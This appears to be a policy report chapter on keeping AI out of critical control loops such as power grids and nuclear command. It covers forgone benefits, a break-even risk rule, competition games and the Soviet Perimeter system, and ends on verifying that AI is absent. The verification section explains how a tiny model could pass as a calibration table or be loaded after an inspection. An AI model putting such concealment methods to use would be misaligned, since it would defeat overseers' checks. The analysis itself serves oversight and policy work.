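Before a new power station can connect to the grid, the operator has to study whether the network can carry its output. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, tested software called SUGAR on a large study that had taken nearly two years by hand. David Rosner, a commissioner at the US energy regulator FERC, wrote in *Docket No. ER25-1594-000* (2025) that the software reproduced the study in ten days with largely similar results. SUGAR also found more than 99% of the network constraints that MISO's existing software had identified.

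But most of this gain comes from conventional software, not AI. In ESIG's *Speeding up Interconnection Studies* (2025), MISO and the developer describe a program that calculates power flows and follows written rules to choose network upgrades. Rosner treated AI as a separate, later possibility. A ban on machine learning would therefore leave this software in place.

The faster studies have also not yet cleared the queue. MISO uses SUGAR only in the first of three study phases. Westphal (2025) reported in *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation* that full cycles were taking three to four years instead of about one, partly because MISO has to repeat studies when projects drop out late. By January 2026 the 2022 and 2023 cycles were behind schedule again, according to RTO Insider's *Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables (SUGAR)*. MISO (2026) nevertheless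 told the regulator in May that the technology was producing study results in record time.

PJM, another large US grid operator, uses AI to help process connection applications. Its HyperQ tool, from Google's Tapestry project, picks out the parts of application documents that staff should review. PJM (2026) expects this to shorten studies but is still evaluating the effect. pv magazine USA's *Grid operator PJM enters collaboration to streamline interconnection applications* (2025) reported that Google and Tapestry commissioned an estimate from the consultancy Deloitte, which found that building energy infrastructure faster in PJM's region could contribute about $21 billion a year. That estimate covers faster building in general, not the effect of HyperQ. Excluding AI from the control loop would not affect HyperQ, because it reads application documents.

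### Gains closer to the controls

Some savings depend on AI working at the speed of grid operations. Electricity spreads over every available path, so one overloaded line can force an operator to turn down a cheap power station and turn up an expensive one. Disconnecting a different line sometimes shifts the flow and removes the bottleneck. But a large grid has far too many combinations of lines to check as demand changes.

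*Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching* (2026) describes a model that estimates how much disconnecting each transmission line would save, which guides the search for lines to disconnect. In a simulation of a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 connection points and many new data centres, the method cut generation costs by 32%. It also cut the total that customers would pay at local prices by 94%. This suggests the simulated grid was extremely congested to begin with, so the saving on a real grid could be much smaller.

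A dispatcher could approve each disconnection, which would keep the model in an advisory role. This would lose some of the saving whenever demand changed faster than the dispatcher could respond, but some delay would be worth accepting because disconnecting the wrong line could overload others and cause a blackout. A conventional program could check each proposal before the dispatcher reviewed it.

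Two US power companies report gains from less direct uses of AI, according to *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026): $20 million from choosing more efficiently which generators to run, and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting. The hourly figure is a maximum, so multiplying it by the hours in a year would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has made the broadest estimates. Its *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* projects that AI could save power plants worldwide up to $110 billion a year in fuel, operation and maintenance by 2035, and that it could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing power lines. Both projections assume that the industry overcomes many of the present barriers to adoption, and the agency acknowledges that benefits are hard to quantify across the whole sector. Enlit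 World also reports an IEA estimate that AI could shorten outages by 30–50% by locating faults faster.

| Use | Best evidence | Does the gain need AI inside the loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Solar forecasting | Measured accuracy; estimated savings | No |
| Connection studies | Operator's test of software that is mostly not AI | No |
| Predicting maintenance needs | IEA projection | No |
| Locating faults | IEA estimate | No, unless AI also reroutes the power |
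| Choosing which generators to run | Companies' own reports | No, if staff approve the schedule |
| Switching lines in real time | Simulation | Partly, because approval takes time |

An exclusion deprives a utility only of gains it would otherwise have achieved, and many utilities would not achieve these gains anyway. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers had tried many proposed uses only in laboratories or other limited settings, and that smaller operators often lacked the money and expertise to adopt them. Adoption has grown since then, but *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit still limit it.

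### What nuclear forces would forgo

There is too little public data on nuclear command to measure what a country loses by excluding AI from it. Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any specific task in nuclear command. Outsiders can describe what AI might add, but they cannot compare a warning centre's performance with and without it.

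The most important possible gain from AI is faster sorting of sensor data, which General Cotton hoped for. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, adds that AI could reroute messages around jammed or damaged communication links. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to pick out missiles in cluttered data, but this does not show how much time a president would gain.

The missile's flight time limits how much warning time AI can add. AI can only detect the launch sooner or shorten the analysis. If leaders have ten minutes and analysts now use three of them, a model that did the analysis in one minute would give the leaders two more minutes to decide. That might matter a great deal, but they could lose those minutes if they had to ask how the model reached its conclusion.

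Excluding machine learning would still allow fixed programs like those early-warning systems used decades ago, so warning officers would not have to go back to watching raw radar signals. Hays explains that US early-warning radars designed in the 1950s already filtered cluttered signals automatically, and that satellites were automatically recognising the heat of missile launches by the 1970s.

An exclusion limited to warning, message routing and launch would keep the benefits of several other uses of AI. Hays rates it as low risk to use AI to predict antenna maintenance, monitor the condition of equipment or imitate an enemy in training exercises. Lin adds the screening of staff who have access to nuclear weapons. The US Defense Department continuously evaluates these staff for signs of unreliability, such as financial trouble or drug misuse, and AI could flag cases for a person to review.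 The exclusion would give up the benefits of automatic message rerouting, but Hays warns that such rerouting could accidentally cut key decision-makers out of a crisis.

### Paying for isolation

An owner who enforces exclusion by isolating a network has several further costs:

- **Duplicate equipment.** An isolated network cannot borrow servers from the business network, so the owner has to buy and maintain a second set.
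- **Staff.** One post that somebody must fill day and night takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time employees after holidays and training. At an illustrative $150,000 each, that is $750,000 a year.
- **Slower updates.** Staff have to check each patch and carry it in by hand. Known flaws therefore stay open longer, although fewer attackers can reach them.
- **Lost vendor support.** A supplier who can't log in remotely has to send a technician, so a breakdown may last longer.

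A large power company can spread these costs over millions of customers, while a small water utility might struggle to pay for one more employee.

Only part of the cost of isolation should be counted as a cost of excluding AI, because isolation also protects against human attackers, and a utility that follows CI Fortify has to prepare for it anyway. Some ways of excluding AI don't require isolation. An owner can buy a controller without AI features, or have the supplier switch them off, and keep the existing network.

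Excluding AI also avoids some expenses and problems. According to CISA and its partners, owners who use AI may need extra computing hardware and more security to protect the new routes into their networks. Older equipment may not supply data in a form that a model can use. Engineers have to keep testing the model because its accuracy can fall when the plant changes. False alarms could also cause unnecessary shutdowns. The guidance's figures of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs are targets in a fictional generator case, not evidence of what AI saves.

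### Skill as a cost on both sides

Exclusion works only if people can run the plant without AI. They may also have to run it by hand if its ordinary automation fails. SANS's 2026 survey found that few organisations can operate by hand for more than two days. Many owners would have to pay for drills, simulators and cover for staff in training.

Using AI creates a different skill problem. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss a safety problem that the AI has missed. A New York audit of utilities found a risk in their "growing dependency" on AI, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

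Neither banning AI nor adopting it preserves manual skill by itself. Grid dispatchers have long left routine generation signals to a fixed program, so banning AI would not give them practice at sending the signals themselves. An owner who uses AI also needs a fallback, so a utility that cancels its drills after adopting AI will appear to save money only until the AI fails. The joint guidance recommends training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or what they can see and hear. That training overlaps with what an owner without AI would need, so the cost of manual practice should be counted under both policies.

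### A break-even rule

An owner can compare these costs and benefits with a simple rule. Exclude the AI if:

p × L > r × L + B

- p is the chance each year that the AI causes a disaster.
- L is the loss from a disaster, in dollars.
- r is the attack risk that the AI removes: the yearly chance of a disastrous attack without the AI, minus the chance with it.
- B is the value of the AI's other benefits each year, in dollars. It includes any exclusion costs that the owner avoids, minus the cost of running the AI.

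Dividing by L gives the break-even chance, r + B/L. If p is higher than this, the AI does more expected harm than good.

As an illustration, suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, the AI cuts the yearly risk of a disastrous attack from 1.0% to 0.6%, and its other benefits are worth $50 million a year. The lower attack risk is worth $400 million a year, which brings the total benefit to $450 million a year. The AI breaks even if its own chance of causing a disaster is 0.45% a year ($450 million divided by $100 billion), or about one disaster every 222 years. The owner should exclude the AI if the chance is higher than that.

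Most of the $450 million comes from preventing attacks. The table shows how the answer changes under other assumptions.

| Case | Total benefit ÷ loss if the AI fails | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $450 million ÷ $100 billion | 0.45% |
| The AI does not prevent attacks | $50 million ÷ $100 billion | 0.05% |
| AI outside the loop has already cut the attack risk to 0.7% | $150 million ÷ $100 billion | 0.15% |
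| Ten regions share one model, and a joint failure doubles the damage | $4.5 billion ÷ $2 trillion | 0.225% |
| An AI error could start a nuclear war, but attacks still cost $100 billion | $450 million ÷ $100 trillion | 0.00045% |

The third case is probably the most useful for a power company. AI can find flaws and forecast demand from outside the loop, so the owner should count only the extra benefit of AI inside the loop over the best arrangement outside it. On the public evidence about grids, that extra benefit seems small for most uses. If AI outside the loop also provides most of the $50 million, the break-even chance falls further.

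### Nuclear war, unknown odds and shared failures

The rule can be applied to nuclear command without putting a price on nuclear war. If an AI error and the attack the AI prevents would both lead to war, L is the same in both cases and so large that B hardly matters. The decision then depends only on whether the AI removes more risk of war than it adds.

However, the two losses may differ greatly. An AI that protects a communications link might prevent an expensive breakdown, but its own error could contribute to a war. In the last row of the table, the assumed loss from the war is a thousand times the loss from the attack, which makes the break-even chance a thousand times lower.

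Some people would reject this kind of calculation for nuclear weapons, because no yearly saving can compensate for a loss from which a country might never recover. They could instead set a fixed limit on the risk, such as Saltini and Pan's one in 10 million per year, and refuse any AI that exceeds it. Lin also doubts that one measure can capture everything that matters, since he argues that his criteria for safer uses have no common scale. He would have governments consider how many of the criteria a proposed use meets.

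Nobody knows p precisely, and testing gives only a rough limit. By the 3/*n* rule for independent trials, engineers would need about 667 years of faultless operation to be 95% confident that p was below 0.45%. They could collect that experience in one year from 667 similar plants, but only if the plants failed independently, which they would not if they all used the same model.

If experts can say only that p lies between 0.01% and 2% a year, an owner can still compare the costs of wrongly excluding and wrongly admitting an AI. In the basic example, excluding an AI whose true risk was 0.01% would forgo about $440 million a year in expected net benefits. Admitting one whose true risk was 2% would cost an expected net $1.55 billion or so a year. If both ends of the range are equally plausible, exclusion is the better choice. Meanwhile, the owner could run the model on exported data and compare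 its proposals with what the operators did, which might narrow the range without giving the model any control. The same caution applies to r, since a vendor's promised 40% cut in attacks might turn out to be much smaller.

When a failure can hit every region at once, the break-even chance depends on whether it is calculated for one region or for the whole country. Ten regional grids can normally help one another with power, repair crews and spare transformers. If they all used the same model and it failed everywhere at once, none could help the others, so the damage might be twice that of ten separate disasters. The break-even chance would then fall from 0.45% to 0.225%. A region considering only its own losses would still use 0.45%, and might accept a model too dangerous for the country as a whole. A regulator could correct this by doing the calculation for all ten regions together, or by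 requiring them to use different models.

If the AI prevented an attack that would otherwise have hit all ten regions at once, perhaps through a common supplier's update, its benefit would also grow, and the break-even chance would return to about 0.425%. A shared model is therefore easier to justify against attacks that would hit the regions together than against attacks that would have to take them one at a time.

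## Whether exclusion survives competition

The break-even rule assumes each owner decides alone, but many owners have rivals. A state or company that would rather keep AI out of a system may let it in for fear of falling behind. According to the erosion argument, one side adopts AI and gains an advantage, the others follow, and soon nobody excludes it. Whether the others have to follow depends on what each side stands to gain and lose.

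### Two games

Suppose two rivals must each choose whether to exclude AI from a system or adopt it, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers show how much each side values each outcome.

| Outcome for one side | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both exclude | 3 | 4 |
| It adopts alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both adopt | 2 | 2 |
| It excludes alone | 1 | 1 |

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. A side that adopts AI gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival excludes it, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival also adopts it. Each side therefore adopts AI regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by excluding it.

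In the second game, both sides like shared exclusion best, and each does best by copying the other. Let p be the probability that the rival excludes AI. The average payoffs are:

Exclude: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

Adopt: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

A side does better by excluding if p, the chance that its rival also excludes, is above one half. At 60%, it expects 2.8 from excluding and 2.6 from adopting. At 40%, adopting is better, so suspicion alone can end an exclusion that both sides wanted to keep.

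The threshold depends on how dangerous it is for a side to exclude AI alone. If that outcome were worth 1.8 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to a one-in-six chance that the rival was excluding AI too. If it were worth more than 2, excluding AI would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

Exclusion can also survive in the first game if the rivals play it repeatedly and each would respond to the other's adoption by adopting permanently. A side that breaks the exclusion gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. Neither side gains overall by breaking it if each values the next round at least half as much as the current one. If the rival takes one extra round to notice, this threshold rises from 50% to about 71%. Exclusion therefore lasts longer between patient rivals who can quickly detect a breach.

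### Nuclear states and the Soviet Perimeter system

A nuclear state has secure retaliation if enough of its weapons would survive any first strike to devastate the attacker. Missile submarines at sea give several states this ability. A rival that automated its launches would still face destruction if it attacked such a state, so the state would gain little by automating its own and would add a risk of accidental war. For the launch decision, these states are at least in the second game, and may do best by excluding AI whatever their rivals do. The first game better fits a state whose weapons or leaders might not survive long enough to retaliate.

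In the 1970s, Soviet planners devised Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to make sure that the Soviet Union could strike back even after an attack had killed its top commanders. Blair (1993) describes a test on 13 November 1984 in which two long-range missiles took off 40 minutes apart. The system went into service at about that time.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, explain how Perimeter detected an attack and passed on the authority to launch. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, adds details of the bunker and the missiles. Together with the leaders' decision to activate it, the process had five steps:

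1. Soviet leaders switched the system on, which they would do only if they feared losing control of their forces.
2. Sensors looked for the radiation, ground shocks and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they found one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it could not, launch authority passed to duty officers in a deep bunker.
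5. If the officers acted, command missiles flew over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, which could take off even if their own crews were dead.

The second, third and fifth steps were automatic, but people controlled the first and made the final decision in the fourth. Blair wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads "automatically", which is true of the last step but misleading about the whole process. Perimeter followed fixed rules and involved no machine learning, so a ban on AI would not have prevented it.

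The United States learned about Perimeter and did not build an equivalent. That is evidence against the erosion argument, because in the first game it would have had to build one too. It could safely do without one, since it had submarines at sea and airborne command posts. Britain deals with the same danger without any automation. Each prime minister writes letters telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

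Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argue in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States can no longer rely on such arrangements. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, they note, while land-based missiles take about 30 minutes and submarine-launched ones about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six. They suggest that the president could choose responses in advance, and AI would then detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces. This would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat and no officer in a bunker would make the final decision.

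Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that AI has many failures and that there are no practice nuclear wars to learn from. They also describe three alternatives to automation: forces more likely to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first when intelligence indicates an imminent attack, and placing US missiles close to rivals to push them into arms control. The first undermines the case for automation, because the president does not have to respond within six minutes if enough weapons can survive. Mobile missiles would be expensive, but submarines already provide much of this protection.

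The US government has not taken up the proposal. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that adding AI to nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, including on cybersecurity for NC3, but the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. This suggests that the nuclear powers are not yet racing to automate NC3. It is weaker evidence of lasting restraint, because a department that is only busy with other work could change its priorities within a year.

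### Would an automated threat work?

A state might also automate its launches to make its threats more believable. A threat of nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer would carry it out anyway. This is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

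Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically once its warning systems detected a NATO attack. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

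*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier draft, reports that the first study surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, with about 400 reading each version. The second surveyed about 1,060 people in February 2024 and dropped a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of parliament, who each read both versions in random order.

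| Effect of automating the threat | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | No significant change (about 39% in both versions) |
| Willingness to defy it | Lower; strong opposition to defying it rose from 10.9% to 20% | No significant change | Down about 9 percentage points |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 percentage points | Up | No significant change |

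The results partly support the idea, but they are inconsistent. Automation made the threat more credible to the public but not to the MPs, who nevertheless became less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates, or expected that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. They conclude that the incentive to automate is "somewhat limited" because automation did not make the threat more credible to MPs.

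Real governments would have even less reason to expect this advantage. The participants knew that the system was on, whereas a real opponent might suspect a bluff. The first study also looked for disadvantages to the threatening state, such as more British support for military spending, and found no significant effect. But a survey of its opponents can't measure the greatest danger to that state, which is that its own machine could start a nuclear war over a false alarm. The country would probably not survive.

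The experiment still shows how the second game could turn into the first. If leaders came to believe that automated threats win crises, they might prefer adopting automation alone to shared exclusion. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) contrasts this aggressive use with Perimeter, whose purpose was defensive. A state that can reliably retaliate doesn't need a system like Perimeter, but its leaders can still be tempted to use automation for blackmail.

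### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Competition among AI companies is closer to the first game. Their products are similar enough for a large customer to switch, so a company that refuses a use may lose the sale without preventing the use. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over one such refusal. It concerned weapons and surveillance, not power grids or nuclear command, but it shows what can happen when one supplier tries to maintain an exclusion alone.

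US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

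In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so every other supplier faced the same demand. By February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Claude was then the only model on the military's classified systems.

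In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, explained why the company excluded fully autonomous weapons. He accepted partly autonomous weapons and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence, but he argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. Anthropic might therefore drop the exclusion once the technology improved.

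Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. The two sides seem to have disagreed less about these uses than about who could rule them out. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that armed forces face operational uncertainty if the supplier of a critical tool reserves control over lawful uses of it. That is a reasonable objection to letting a company set the limits, but it does not apply to limits set by Congress.

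On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Three days later President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, OpenAI said the contract respected its guardrails, including one against mass domestic surveillance, and had more safeguards than any earlier deal of this kind. By 1 May the Pentagon had classified-network agreements with seven companies according to DW, or eight according to DefenseScoop (2026), which counted Oracle. The Miami Herald reported that the companies had accepted the "any lawful use" standard.

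The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted legally. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, although the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a designation made under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

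The dispute supports the erosion argument in one respect. Anthropic's refusal did not keep advanced AI off the classified networks, because its competitors supplied their models. But ordinary competition explains only part of what happened. The Pentagon set the same terms for every supplier and then punished the one that refused. In the first game, that punishment would lower the payoff for excluding alone below 1. The outcome doesn't show that the Pentagon has used any of these models in autonomous weapons.

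### Drones that lose their pilots

Drone warfare in Ukraine is a clearer case of competition removing people from a control loop. Most small attack drones need a radio link to a pilot, and both armies jam those links. The jamming is often worst near the target, so a drone may lose the link in the last few hundred metres. Manufacturers responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone the rest of the way.

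Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army that refused such software would need several times as many drones to hit the same number of targets, so it has a reason to adopt the software whether or not its enemy does. The pilot still chooses the target in most of these systems, but each improvement in jamming gives engineers a reason to have the software take over earlier in the flight.

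Both armies also keep human pilots in control by flying drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but it shows that armies can sometimes fix a broken link between pilot and drone without replacing the pilot.

Operators of critical infrastructure have more ways to keep human control when a communications link fails than a drone pilot does. A power station can keep staff on site, and a grid operator can install a second communications line. Nuclear command is a harder case, because an attack might destroy both the leaders and their links to the forces. The Soviet Perimeter system and Britain's letters of last resort both address that problem, but only Perimeter needed automation.

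### AI that comes with the equipment

Grid companies have less reason to race than armies or AI companies do. The company that owns the local wires usually has a monopoly, so its customers cannot switch to a neighbour that uses AI. Companies that generate or trade electricity do compete, and better forecasts can earn them money, but forecasting tools work outside the control loop. A utility loses little if another utility is first to put AI inside the loop. Neither game describes this situation well, because a utility benefits about as much from excluding AI whatever its neighbours do, and its choice does not change whether attackers use AI.

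Exclusion on the grid is more likely to erode through purchasing. Equipment suppliers compete for customers who want AI features. Siemens, for example, sells a module that runs neural networks alongside its industrial controllers, and Rockwell Automation has sold a machine-learning module that fits into the same rack as its controllers. Both also offer AI assistants that help engineers write control programs. These products are still optional, but CISA and its partners have warned that some operational technology devices now come with AI built in. A utility could bring AI into its control loop by replacing a worn-out controller with the current version.

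An owner who wants a version without AI may have to pay for it. Suppose a supplier would spend $5 million to develop, test and support a separate AI-free controller. If 50 utilities shared that cost, each would pay $100,000, and many would give up on it, but with 500 utilities the share would fall to $10,000. Utilities could therefore preserve exclusion by agreeing on a common specification, and a regulator could do so by requiring every supplier to include a reliable off switch for the AI. Because controllers often stay in service for decades, exclusion erodes slowly and is slow to restore.

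### Exclusions that lasted or came back

Some industries have kept a new technology out of critical systems for decades, and one removed a technology it had already adopted widely. These cases show what makes an exclusion last, although none of them began as a ban on AI.

American states adopted paperless voting machines and later began removing them. After Florida's dispute over punch-card ballots in 2000, Congress paid states to modernise their voting equipment, and many bought touch-screen machines that recorded votes only in electronic memory. Security researchers showed that an attacker could alter the results without leaving a trace, and Russian interference in the 2016 election made officials take this danger more seriously. Virginia withdrew its approval of paperless machines in September 2017, two months before a statewide election. In 2019 a federal judge barred Georgia from using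 its paperless machines after that year. Congress helped states buy replacements by providing $380 million for election security in 2018 and another $425 million in late 2019.

Chris Krebs, CISA's director at the time, said about 82% of votes had a paper record in 2016 and 95% in 2020. The Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, put the figure at about 98% by 2024. Officials still use computers to count most of these ballots, but they made sure that people could check the result without trusting a computer. This is similar to keeping an AI-free route from the sensors to a warning officer.

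Aviation has kept machine learning out of the most critical flight software without a specific ban. Regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Under the usual standard, DO-178C, developers must trace the code to written requirements and test that every condition in each decision works as intended. They can't do this for a trained model, because no engineer can match one of its millions of numbers to a requirement. Boeing and Airbus compete fiercely, but neither can gain by letting such a model run the flight controls if regulators won't certify the aircraft.

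Certification does not remove the pressure to move fast. Boeing rushed to develop the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus, and US regulators left much of the safety assessment to the company. The aircraft's flight-control software, which followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The exclusion of machine learning had stayed in place while the checks on ordinary software weakened. American and European regulators are working on ways to certify machine learning, so the exclusion may shrink as testing methods improve.

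Nuclear power stations have been even slower to change. Since 1993 the NRC has required designers of digital safety systems to consider a software fault that disables every copy of a system at once. If such a fault could defeat a safety function, the plant normally needs a different means of performing it. Many US plants found it easier to keep their analog equipment. No US plant had a fully digital reactor protection system until 2011, when the Oconee plant in South Carolina installed one. In 2023 the NRC gave designers more flexibility in dealing with these faults. The old policy protected plants from them, but it also left owners searching for spare parts that few companies still made.

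Financial regulators, by contrast, left automated traders in place after the "flash crash" of 2010 and added rules that pause trading when prices move too fast. Schwartz and Horowitz recall that automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes during the crash.

| System | Does someone have to approve the technology first? | Who suffers if it fails? | Reward for moving first |
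|---|---|---|---|
| Voting machines | Yes, usually state officials | Voters, and officials who must defend the result | Small |
| Flight-critical software | Yes, aviation regulators | Passengers, and makers and airlines that face lawsuits | Large, but only after certification |
| Reactor safety systems | Yes, the NRC | The public, and an owner whose reactor must shut down | Small |
| Automated share trading | Mostly no | Investors across the market | Very large |

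The three exclusions that held or returned all had an authority that could refuse approval and someone clearly accountable for failures. In two of them, there was also little to gain from speed. Four cases are too few to prove which condition matters most, but the aviation case suggests that a strong regulator can offset a large gain from speed. In the first game, a penalty of more than 1 for adopting AI has the same effect, because excluding AI then gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does.

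Power grids already meet most of these conditions. They have regulators and identifiable owners, and utilities gain little from putting AI in the control loop before their neighbours do. No authority can penalise nuclear states, so their restraint depends on being able to retaliate after a first strike and on what they believe about one another. AI companies gain a great deal from speed, and few regulators can stop them from giving AI agents more access to their own systems. They will probably maintain a voluntary exclusion only while they give up little by doing so, unless governments penalise companies that abandon it.

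## Whether anyone can check that AI is absent

A government can penalise a company for ceasing to exclude AI only if somebody notices. Two rivals that each keep AI out only if the other does also need a way to check whether the other is complying.

How hard it is to confirm that a system contains no AI depends on who is checking. An operator can open every cabinet in its own plant and question its staff. A regulator can demand records and send inspectors, but it relies on the operator to show them everything. A state checking a rival's nuclear command learns only what the rival shows it and what its own spies and satellites pick up.

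### Why absence is hard to prove

Finding one trained model in one controller proves that AI is present, but to prove that it is absent, an inspector has to look everywhere a model could be, and models can be tiny. A neural network that takes ten sensor readings, passes them through two layers of 32 units and produces one output consists of 1,441 numbers, which fill less than six kilobytes. A typical phone photo is hundreds of times larger. Some ordinary controllers already run small models, so an inspector cannot just look for special AI chips. Someone who found the network's numbers in a controller's memory might mistake them for a calibration table.

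Software can also change after the inspection. An engineer can load a new program in minutes and remove it before the next visit.

Watching how a system behaves rarely shows whether AI is involved. On the power grid, a model trained to copy the formula for the area control error would send almost the same signals as the formula, and might differ only on rare readings. If a person acts on a model's advice, outsiders see only the person's decision.

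The owners of the most sensitive systems have the strongest reasons to keep inspectors out. The US National Security Commission on AI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021) concluded that foreign inspectors would need short-notice access to an autonomous weapon's underlying code. The commission thought states were unlikely to agree to this, because revealing the code would endanger the weapon's security. States probably guard the code in their nuclear command systems at least as closely.

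Inspectors also need to know which uses of AI the rule forbids. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) reports that participants in expert workshops broadly agreed that AI was already in parts of nuclear command, mainly early warning and signals processing. If they are right, a search for any AI would find some. Checking whether a model can perform particular steps, such as sending a launch order, would be more useful.

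### Lessons from counting missiles

Nuclear inspectors have solved some similar problems, mostly with simple methods, which Baker (2023) reviewed in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Under several treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) told each other where their missiles were, and each side's inspectors counted and measured the other's missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks civil stocks of uranium and plutonium in much the same way. Its inspectors count containers, tip them to test their weight and take samples. They also put seals and cameras on stored material so they do not have to measure it all again.

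The IAEA saves more work by checking only a random sample of items. A regulator could do the same with controllers. Suppose a company has 1,000 controllers and 50 of them contain a forbidden model. Inspectors who examine about 60 at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 50. If only one controller contains a model, they must examine 950 for the same chance. These figures assume that inspectors recognise a model whenever they see one. If they recognise it only half the time, they need to examine about 120 controllers for a 95% chance of finding one of the 50. If only one controller contains a model, examining all 1,000 gives them only a 50% chance of finding it.

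Recognising a missile is much easier than confirming that AI is absent. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz point out that trained experts can independently check such physical measurements, and argue that AI has no equivalent. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes the same point about data centres, where inspectors would find no physical traces that separate permitted computation from prohibited computation.

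Baker found that the strongest system for each type of nuclear treaty had no known major failures, although few states had seriously tried to cheat. The IAEA's earlier system did much worse. It concentrated on the sites that governments had declared and missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Part of Iraq's weapons programme was in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. A regulator who examined only the controllers on an owner's list could similarly miss any that the owner left off.

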